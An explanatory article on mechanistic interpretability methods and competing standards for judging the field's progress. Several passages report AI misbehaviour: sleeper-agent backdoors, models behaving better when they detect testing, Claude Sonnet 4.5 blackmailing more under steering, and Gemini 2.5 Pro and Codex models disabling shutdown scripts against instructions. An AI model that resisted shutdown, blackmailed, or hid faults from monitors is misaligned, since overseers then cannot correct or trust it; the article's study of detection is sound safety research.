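# Mechanistic interpretability: what proponents and skeptics count as evidence of progress

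## How researchers look inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by their internal parts and computations. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose a model's architecture, training data and learning procedure, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Training produces billions of unlabelled numbers, called weights. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes one early definition of the field, which compares the task to working backwards from a compiled program to readable source code.

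Much of the interest in mechanistic interpretability comes from AI safety. Behavioural tests show only what a model does on the inputs that testers try. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that two models can give the same answers while computing them in very different ways, and one may use a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Reading the computation directly might catch both problems. In 2025, researchers began to dispute openly whether anyone can do this for a large model or is getting closer, and they also disagree about which techniques belong to the field.

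### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and turns the list at the last position into a score for every token that might come next. An activation is the list at one layer for one token. The model computes new activations for every input, while its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. A list of $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and most methods in this field amount to geometry in that space.

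Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a standard transformer has two main components. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes information within one position in the text, while attention moves information between positions, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues put it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Neither component overwrites the list of numbers it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, and the running total is the residual stream. If we leave out some rescaling steps,

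$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ are the updates from that layer's two components, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention update has gone in but before the MLP's. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting list plus everything the components have added so far. This is a lucky property for researchers. They can take one component's contribution out of the sum, or swap it for another, and watch what happens further on.

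### More concepts than dimensions

Neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, are the obvious parts to study first. There is some reason to expect each one to mean something by itself, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each number separately (a common choice, the ReLU, sets negative values to zero). The residual stream has no such step. One could rotate all its axes and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes, so there is no similar reason to expect its individual numbers to be meaningful.

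Some neurons in image models respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Many neurons in these models are polysemantic, which means they respond to several things that have nothing obvious in common.

Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation and built a small network to demonstrate it. The network must compress five features, which are properties an input may or may not have, into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features are present most of the time, the network keeps the two most important ones, places them at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is rare, the network stores more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them, which is called superposition.

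For example, suppose five concepts (blue, tax, dog, Texas and irony, in that order around a circle) have directions in a plane that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To read off a concept, we measure how far the activation extends along its direction. If only blue is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1 for blue, 0.31 for its neighbours tax and irony, and −0.81 for dog and Texas. We then subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only blue, at 0.69. If blue and dog are both present, each with strength 1, their directions partly cancel. Both readings drop to 0.19 and become zero after the subtraction. Tax, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.62 and stays positive, although it is absent from the input.

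So the scheme helps only when such collisions are rare, which is why the sparsity of features (how rarely each one appears) matters so much in the experiment. The pentagon also explains polysemantic neurons. If one of the two stored numbers measures distance along the blue direction, that number goes up for blue and, more weakly, for tax and irony. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than it has dimensions, all nearly at right angles to one another, with much less interference between any two of them.

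All this is well established for toy networks and synthetic data. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give every feature its own. This account also relies on each concept corresponding to a direction. There is good evidence that some concepts do, but there are known counterexamples, so the claim that all of them do looks too strong.

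### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts share neurons, researchers have to recover each concept's direction to read it. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They run the language model over a large body of text, record the activations at one chosen place, and train the SAE on those recordings without changing the language model.

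The encoder takes an activation $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, and computes a longer list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,h + b_{\text{in}})$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ is a matrix of learned weights and $b_{\text{in}}$ is a list of learned offsets. The list $z$ has one entry for each feature in the dictionary. If $d = 4{,}096$ and the dictionary is eight times as large, $z$ has 32,768 entries.

The list $z$ is the sparse code. Training pushes most of its entries to exactly zero, so only a small number, perhaps several dozen, are active for any one token. An entry's size gives the strength of its feature.

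The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the code:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

Each column of the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in activation space, and those columns are the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is thus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. (Many versions add a constant offset here too.)

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

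$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\;\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert z \rVert_1\;\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_h$ means an average over the recorded activations. The term $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$ is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each number in $h$ and its counterpart in $\hat{h}$. The term $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the code. The researcher chooses the positive number $\lambda$, which sets how heavily this sum counts. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

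The penalty is based on the sum of the code entries' sizes. The count of active features would be a more natural choice, but it changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. The SAE could lower the penalty without switching any features off by making its code entries tiny and its dictionary directions very long, so researchers hold every direction at length one. The penalty also makes features come out weaker than they really are, because it grows with their strength, and this is harder to avoid. Later designs deal with this problem in various ways. One of the simplest, the top-$k$ SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code.

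The result is a dictionary of unnamed directions. To name one, researchers (or, more often now, another language model) read the passages on which it is most active and guess what they have in common. Both the guess and the dictionary need testing, because the loss has no term for human concepts or the model's later computation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an ever larger and sparser dictionary would end up with one entry per data point, and would explain very little even though it reconstructed the activations very well. They add that an SAE describes activations, while the mechanisms that produce them are in the weights.

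### Circuits and the experiments that test them

A list of active features shows what is present at one point in the network, but not what the model does with it. To learn that, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected internal parts that together carry out one behaviour. The parts may be MLPs, single features or attention heads (the units that work side by side within an attention layer), and the connections carry one part's output to another.

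In a well-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It could reach that same answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or by recalling the ending of a similar sentence it memorised in training.

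To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to which others on the way to the answer. The features came from transcoders, which use a sparse code as SAEs do, but to predict an MLP's output from its input rather than to reconstruct an activation. A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP in the analysis. The graph contained an internal step at which the model represents Texas and a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step reasoning and the shortcut ran in parallel.

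A graph of this kind is a hypothesis, because the transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces, and a feature labeled "Texas" may have some other function. Researchers test the hypothesis by intervening in the model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

In ablation, the cruder kind of intervention, the researcher removes a part of the model by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, then runs the rest as usual. If the Texas features matter, the score for "Austin" should fall. Activation patching is more precise. The researcher replaces a part's activation with the one it had on a different input. Suppose we run the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, save the activations thought to represent the state, and insert them into the Dallas run. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should shift towards "Sacramento". This is a much stronger test than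 ablation, because damage can spoil an answer for many reasons but is unlikely to produce the capital of California by accident. Lindsey and colleagues report that they could manipulate the Texas step as well as see it.

One formula covers both kinds of experiment:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

$f(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$. $S$ is the part under test, and the arrow in the second term means that the activation of $S$ has been replaced by $\tilde{h}_S$, which may be zero, an average, or a value from another run. $M$ reduces the output to one number, such as the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". $s_S(x)$ measures how much $S$ contributed on that input.

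Researchers use such measurements to judge faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed explanation matches what the model computes. Barez and colleagues describe two common requirements. The circuit should be necessary, meaning the behaviour suffers without it, and sufficient, meaning the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit carries activations from another, unhelpful input. Small circuits rarely meet both requirements in full, partly because models can have redundant routes to the same answer. In the Dallas case, the model might still answer "Austin" after a researcher ablated the Texas features, if the shortcut were strong enough to produce the answer alone. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the Texas step did nothing.

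### Probes and steering vectors

Two further techniques use activations while asking for much less understanding of how they arise. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a concept or a state. The recipe is ordinary machine learning. Collect inputs with known labels (say, honest and dishonest statements), record the model's activations on each, and fit a formula such as

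$$\hat{y} = g(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are the learned direction and offset, $g$ turns the result into a probability, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The researcher needs labelled examples and access to the activations. No theory of how the model tells the two cases apart is necessary.

However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activation. The model may never use it, and the probe may have learned to detect something that merely tends to accompany the concept. A partial safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is better evidence of how flexible probes are than of what the model represents. To learn whether the model relies on the information, a researcher has to go back to interventions, for example by erasing the probe's direction from the activation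 and checking whether behaviour changes.

This weakness hardly matters for some purposes. A monitor can be useful for flagging misbehaviour even if no one can explain the mechanism behind it. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A detector built from little more than contrasting "yes" and "no" answers about whether the model was doing something dangerous could identify the triggered cases, even though its builders had shown it neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

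A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations, or subtract from them, to change behaviour. The usual way to get one is to average the activations over inputs that show a behaviour, average them again over inputs that do not, and take the difference:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no behaviour}], \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change, and $\tilde{h}$ is the altered activation that the rest of the model uses. Researchers can apply this method to inputs that a model refuses and inputs that it accepts to get a refusal direction, which can make the model refuse more or less often without retraining.

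Steering gives causal evidence that a probe alone cannot, because changing the direction changes the behaviour. But steering can succeed for reasons the researcher does not understand. The added vector may disturb several features at once, or change the behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use. One direction can control refusal even if the model also represents refusal in other directions.

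### What the name covers

People disagree about whether all of this counts as mechanistic interpretability because they define the term differently. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined it in 2020 to distinguish his group's study of circuits in image models from saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the pixels behind a classification. The work later moved to language models, where an older community of researchers had been probing networks and analysing their internals for years under other names. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings. The narrow technical meaning is research that finds causal mechanisms between a network's input and output, while the broad technical meaning is any research that describes a model's internals. The two cultural meanings are any research from the community around Olah's programme and all interpretability research.

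Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a strict standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They accept only explanations that concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, can be falsified and identify causal mechanisms. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out the last condition, a demanding one, as a continuous, step-by-step causal chain. Barez and colleagues require both work on internals and causal claims based on interventions, so under their definition a probe is not mechanistic until somebody uses its direction to intervene. Sharkey and colleagues define the field more broadly, to include both reverse-engineering, which means taking a network apart to find out what each part does, and searching for parts that match a given concept, as probing does.

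Other researchers see two rival approaches. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues gave the name "representation engineering" to methods that read and control concepts in a model's activations as a whole. They called this a top-down approach, in contrast to bottom-up work on neurons and circuits. On that view, probes and steering vectors belong to representation engineering rather than mechanistic interpretability.

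The interpretability team at Google DeepMind sorts the work by two questions: does it use the model's internals ("white-box") or only its inputs and outputs ("black-box"), and is the aim to understand behaviour or something else? The result, in an appendix to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is this table:

| | Aim: to understand behaviour | Aim: anything else |
|---|---|---|
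| **Uses internals (white-box)** | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals" |
| **Uses only inputs and outputs (black-box)** | Black-box interpretability | Ordinary machine learning |

The upper left cell is deliberately broad and covers any use of internals to explain behaviour. It includes sparse autoencoders, even though the team thinks they leave too much error to count as reverse-engineering. Probes that serve only as alarms belong in the upper right cell. The lower left includes simple methods such as reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. The team used to work only on mechanistic interpretability as the table defines it, but now works on anything that involves either internals or understanding. It considers the name unimportant.

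Which side can claim a result as a success can depend on how interpretability is defined. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic researchers used a steering vector to make the model less inclined to treat safety tests as tests. Google DeepMind classifies this work as "model internals" and says it was not interpretability, because the aim was control. Barez and colleagues present it as a representative example of pragmatic interpretability, one of the research programmes in their survey. It would fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria because it lacks a causal chain, while an advocate of the top-down approach could claim it as a success for representation engineering.

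## What each side says would count as progress

Proponents and skeptics also expect different things from the research, so agreeing on a definition would not end their dispute. Four pieces published between April and December 2025 state these expectations most clearly. They are by the head of an AI company, two skeptics, a team that had recently given up on complete reverse-engineering, and a researcher who had not. All of these writers want evidence of progress, but only some explain what would show that there has been none.

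### Anthropic's bet and Anthropic's goal

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a checkup for advanced models that he compares to a brain scan. It should have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass the model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct the problems they found, and scan it again to see whether the training had worked.

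Amodei makes two claims about timing that readers often merge. He would "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035. He also says Anthropic's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The first claim is a forecast about the whole field, while the second is one company's target. Whether or not Anthropic meets its target, the forecast will remain unsettled in 2027, because it runs for years longer and tools that work on the models of 2027 may not work on much more advanced ones.

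The earlier date seems to be based on how fast AI is developing. Amodei thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how they work. So 2027 looks more like when he wants a working scan than when he expects one.

The goal is hard to apply as a test of progress. Amodei doesn't explain how often a method has to be right to count as reliable. "Most" could mean most kinds of problem, most individual flaws or most of the potential harm, and a scan that caught every harmless quirk but missed a hidden plan to deceive would do well on only some of these measures. It is also unclear which faults qualify as problems, whether interpretability has to find them alone or can be combined with ordinary testing, and whether a simple probe counts as interpretability,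 which would make the goal much easier to reach. The deadline could be the start of 2027, which is less than four weeks away in early December 2026, or the end, which is more than a year away.

The bet fails if no such tool exists by 2035, although somebody would have to decide what qualifies. Amodei doesn't say what would count as failure for the goal. He writes that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, and that every advance adds to our ability to find problems. This is a sensible way to think about reducing risk, but it means that any advance counts as progress and no result would show that the programme is going wrong.

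Amodei thinks that even if researchers had found every concept and circuit in a model, a gap would remain between theory and practical value, so he does not measure progress by how much of a model they have mapped. He looks to experiments in diagnosing faults to help close that gap. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at 3 percent at most.

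In a footnote, Amodei adds that he wants interpretability to serve as a test set for alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. This means it should be an independent check that developers don't use in training. If they train a model to produce clean scans, the check is no longer independent, because the model may learn to hide a problem from the scan without fixing it. Even repeatedly using the scan to adjust training leaks a little information each time. A company could therefore meet the wording of the 2027 goal but not its purpose if it had used the same scan to guide training.

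Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still lists how well developers can look inside a model as one factor in whether people lose control of it. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have meanwhile moved from the long-term aim of full understanding towards research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a window that runs into 2028.

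### What "reliably detect" demands

Suppose a scan catches 90 percent of the models that have a certain flaw, raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the models that don't, and that one model in a hundred has the flaw. (These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real scan.) Out of 10,000 models, 100 have the flaw and the scan catches 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 sound models, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right:

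$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

So about 15 percent of the alarms are correct, even though the scan gives the right verdict on 95 percent of all models. False alarms are the main reason this share is so low. With the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent for half the alarms to be right, and to 0.1 percent for nine in ten to be right. A clean result is more reliable, because only 10 of the 9,415 models that pass the scan have the flaw.

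A developer that scans one model before release can accept these numbers, since it can investigate every alarm by other means. They would be much harder to accept in a monitor for individual conversations, where serious misbehaviour is probably far rarer. If one conversation in 10,000 contains it, fewer than one in 500 of the same scan's alarms would be correct. Amodei also wants the scan to cover a wide range of problems, and each additional check adds false alarms. With 20 independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 64 percent of sound models would trigger at least one alarm.

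A more basic difficulty with the 90 percent figure is that calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many flaws a model has, and nobody knows this for an ordinary commercial model. Researchers can plant flaws in a model and count how many a scan finds, but they then need some reason to think the planted flaws resemble those that arise on their own.

### A record of lasting results

Skeptics prefer to judge the research by what it has already delivered. A month after Amodei published, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott responded in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that the attention mechanistic interpretability receives should depend on its track record, and not mainly on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. By their account, companies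 and research institutes have spent more than a decade and millions of dollars on interpretability without a finding that has "stood the test of time". They also think large models are too complex for this kind of explanation, but their standard doesn't depend on that argument.

Hendrycks and Hiscott do not spell out their test for progress, but their examples make it fairly clear. Pictures meant to show what a neuron responds to often look abstract unless somebody picks out the good ones. One kind of saliency map barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so it can hardly have shown what the model had learned. In the language model BERT, the sentences that most activated one neuron shared an obvious pattern, but it vanished when researchers switched to another dataset. Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion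 weights, performs one task, and the parts they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method used for comparison at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

To meet these demands, a result has to hold on typical cases and new data, and it has to work on a large model without months of labour. It should also do something useful better than a method that takes fewer resources. Several of these demands are ordinary scientific practice. However, Hendrycks and Hiscott treat durability and usefulness as one thing, and a result can be durable without being useful. For example, the discovery of curve-detecting neurons in image models could be replicated every time and still not help anyone make an AI system safer. Their list also includes work that some definitions of the field exclude. Chris Olah's original use of "mechanistic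 interpretability" excluded saliency maps, so the failure of one is weak evidence against the study of circuits.

It's less clear what would change the skeptics' minds. They set no deadline, because they think the field has already failed, and they name no result that would count as a recovery. They don't ask researchers to abandon the subject altogether, but they advise scaling down its resources and planning on the assumption that it will not work out.

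Hendrycks has a stake in the alternative, representation engineering, because he and his colleagues developed it. The essay credits it with making models forget hazardous knowledge, behave more honestly and resist attacks. It criticizes sparse autoencoders partly for doing worse than simpler methods, but does not compare any of these representation engineering results with simpler methods. Amodei also has a stake, since Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

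The two sides may be closer on the scan itself than they seem. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a real MRI detects blood flow and shows which brain areas are associated with certain tasks, but cannot trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. They would welcome an "MRI for AI" that was top-down in the same way. If such a scan met Anthropic's 2027 goal, Amodei could call it a success for interpretability, while Hendrycks and Hiscott could cite it as support for giving up on the mechanistic approach.

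### Payoff on tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also cares about usefulness, but tries to measure it while a project is under way. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues described their method in December 2025, in the post that announced their turn away from full reverse-engineering. They say each project should have a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work) go well. The North Star usually concerns future systems, so researchers cannot test their progress toward it directly and need a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models. A proxy is good if success on it would persuade the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

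For example, if the wider aim is to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers, one North Star would be the ability to detect deception in future systems. A proxy task might be to detect lies that present models tell in natural situations, such as when a user asks whether the model faked some tests. The team acknowledges that researchers would first have to find natural examples and show that they involve something like deception. It also warns that a detector might learn to catch only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and score very well while missing a model that deceives strategically. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways its proxies could mislead it and to replace any that no longer track the North Star.

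In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the following day, Nanda says a finding can disappoint in two ways. It may be false, and he wants an objective task to guard against that because researchers fool themselves very easily. Or it may be true but useless, so he also wants a North Star, or guiding goal, for the research.

The team is especially critical of a measure it used to rely on. In the first half of 2024, it worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that reconstructed activations more accurately with fewer active features. The scores improved, but the researchers did not know how small the error had to be, or what an SAE with a smaller error would let them do. They write that they learned much more once they tried SAEs on particular tasks. They now want people to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps with tasks too, instead of by its approximation error.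 They would still welcome a complicated method that came out of reverse-engineering if it verifiably worked on an important task.

A proxy task can be a practical application or a prediction that follows from an explanation, such as that a certain small change to the prompt will stop a model acting deceptively. But Google DeepMind asks for predictions that go beyond interpretability's own concepts. For example, researchers might report that an SAE feature has causal effects and seems, from the passages that activate it, to represent evaluation awareness. The team considers this weaker evidence than showing that a steering vector made from prompts about evaluation leads the model to blackmail people more often. Someone who distrusts SAEs can dismiss the claim about the feature but can still count instances of blackmail.

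Researchers should also start with the simplest method that might work, a rule the team calls method minimalism. It followed the rule when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was working through a set of maths problems and learned that its next request for a problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished. It had access to the shutdown script, and sometimes it disabled the script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which pointed to confusion about whether to finish the problems or comply. They then changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model complied every time. That was the end of the investigation, and nobody had needed to look at an activation. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models, which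 specialise in coding, occasionally resist shutdown even with this instruction.)

Of the four pieces, the DeepMind team's post has the most definite failure condition for individual projects. Researchers explore for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and should move on to another approach or problem if they cannot then find a proxy task to validate their insights. They may extend the period, but the team advises against doing so more than once. Researchers may choose the proxy task after exploring, to fit what they have found, which makes the condition less strict than it sounds. The team names no result that would count against pragmatic interpretability as a whole. It sets no firm deadline either, but wants its work to pay off within about ten years, with particular weight on the next two to five.

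One commenter on the post doubted that important science can work this way, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected curiosity may produce the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven research to support. They think most researchers already find such research more appealing than practical work, so the field does too much of it relative to its value.

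Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses tasks later and more sparingly, according to an account of its approach in the same post. The team picks an interesting question or behaviour, explores it freely, and uses an objective task as a final check. Its work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing that it was in real use. The model blackmailed more. Searching for the steering vector that produced the most blackmail would have been a mistake, because the researchers would no longer be learning how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. They can optimise a vector to suppress evaluation awareness, but not to change the rate of misbehaviour. Amodei's footnote about test sets rests on the same reasoning.

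Another project that Lindsey supervised started from the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a promising direction in the activations. That finding let them set a specific task, such as making the model more resistant to manipulation by holding its activation at a high value along that direction. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project too early. Nanda and colleagues think looser rules can work for Lindsey's team because it is among the first to study the internals of each new Anthropic model and has unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. They do not expect this to be true of many other groups.

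### Stricter tests of understanding

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion. He argues that it is still worth trying to understand neural networks fully, the goal abandoned in that post. Future systems will probably look very different from current ones, he says, and people can't tell when a safety method might stop working unless they know why it works.

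Gao agrees that research needs good feedback, but wants it to come from testing the explanations themselves. One group of tests concerns feature quality. Researchers describe when a feature is active, for example "on mentions of Texas", and use only that description to predict how active it should be on each token of a text. They then replace the model's real activations with the predicted ones. If the descriptions are accurate and complete, the model should perform as well as before.

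Gao's preferred test of whether a circuit is faithful is causal scrubbing. Researchers start with a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter and what information each part carries. They then replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. In the Dallas example, suppose the hypothesis is that one step carries only the identity of the state. If researchers replace that step's activation with the one from a sentence about Houston, the model should still answer "Austin". If performance falls, the hypothesis is incomplete.

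A common way to score tests of this kind is to calculate how much of the model's performance survives:

$$r = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{expl}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average prediction error. $L_{\text{model}}$ is the error of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{expl}}$ is the error after the swap, and $L_{\text{base}}$ is the error after ablation removes the information. If these errors were 3, 4 and 8, the score would be 4/5, or 0.8. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that does no better than ablation scores 0.

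Gao writes that the strongest metrics researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of "precisely zero", so they have to use weaker ones. Even a small detail can make a test weaker. For example, when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, they often replace those activations with averages from sentences of the same type as the task. Those averages retain whatever the sentences have in common, which can help the circuit. Averages over the model's general pretraining text help it less. Gao and his colleagues used this harder test in their recent work on sparse circuits, but he still considers it weaker than full causal scrubbing.

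By this standard, progress means scoring well on increasingly strict tests. Gao compares this to research on AI capabilities, which has advanced very quickly even though AGI is hard to define. A researcher who adopts a harder test may get a result that looks no more impressive than an older paper's, so Gao wants the field to give much more credit for rigour. His most concrete milestone is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which he hopes would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He sets no date for either and admits that full understanding might not be possible.

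This makes the zeros hard to interpret. Gao takes them to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure improvement, but a skeptic who thinks the goal is impossible would predict the same scores. Only a change in the scores over time could distinguish the two views, and Gao doesn't suggest how long they would have to stay at zero to count against his.

The first commenter on Gao's post asked what full understanding could mean, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a single question is hard to answer with certainty, because one would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes the answer wrong. If Gao would settle for explanations that are more robust than current ones, the commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another commenter argued for deeper understanding on the grounds that developers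 who use a simple internal warning signal to correct a model give it an incentive to hide whatever triggers the signal. Understanding the cause might let them fix the problem itself.

Other advocates of detailed understanding use a simpler measure, the share of neurons that people can easily interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, Nick Cammarata reports a share of 99 to 100 percent for the last layer of an improved image model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. The two figures are compatible because they concern different models, and because a researcher can describe what a neuron responds to without knowing what the network does with it.

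### The standards side by side

If researchers produced a complete and rigorously tested account of GPT-1, Gao would have his milestone, but Nanda and colleagues would ask what task it helped with. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably wait to see whether it lasted and was useful on modern models, and Anthropic would be no closer to its 2027 goal unless the methods carried over. If a simple probe reliably caught deception in the newest models, but nobody understood why it worked, the DeepMind team could count that as a success, and Anthropic would be somewhat closer to its goal. Hendrycks and Hiscott could credit the result to the top-down approach, but it would not improve the scores that interest Gao.

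| Standard | Target | Measure | Deadline | Condition of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's bet | A true "MRI for AI" that works on very advanced models | A high probability of finding a wide range of problems; no figures | 5 to 10 years from April 2025 | Implied: no such tool by 2035 |
| Anthropic's goal | Interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" | Undefined | "By 2027"; start or end of the year unclear | None stated |
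| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Useful results that last | The field's track record | None | No finding that stands the test of time; they think this has already happened |
| Google DeepMind | A North Star that helps AGI go well | Success on a proxy task, starting with the simplest methods | About two weeks for an exploration; payoff within about ten years | For a project, no proxy task that validates it; for the programme, none stated |
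| Lindsey's variant | Insight into an interesting question or behaviour | An objective task as a final check | None fixed | None stated |
| Gao | Full understanding, with an interpretable GPT-1 on the way | Stricter and stricter tests of feature quality and circuit faithfulness | None | None stated |

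## Arguments about whether large models can be explained at all

Gao admits that full understanding of neural networks might not be possible, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is probably out of reach for large ones. Some arguments for that view would rule out a complete explanation that a person could use, while others only give reasons to expect that explanations will be hard to find or check. Researchers' goals also matter. Amodei has written of an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, but Anthropic's 2027 goal is only a tool that finds most problems.

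### Complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that researchers studying large AI models should begin with broad patterns of activity instead of neurons and circuits. They regard these models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of weakly connected parts and properties that a few of those parts would not have. Scientists study other complex systems at a high level. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule of air, and few psychologists try to explain what a person does by measuring the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models largely keep their overall behaviour even when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part.

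Scientists can explain some complex systems without studying their smallest parts, but not all. Weather forecasters can ignore individual molecules because molecules are nearly interchangeable and their effects average out, but the weights in a network are not interchangeable, since training adjusts each one separately. Biologists work at several levels at once. Doctors recognise sickle-cell disease by its symptoms, for example, while biochemists traced it to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin. Circuit researchers also work above the lowest level, since the features they study are usually patterns across many neurons. Much of this disagreement is therefore about which level to study, and general facts about complex systems can't settle that.

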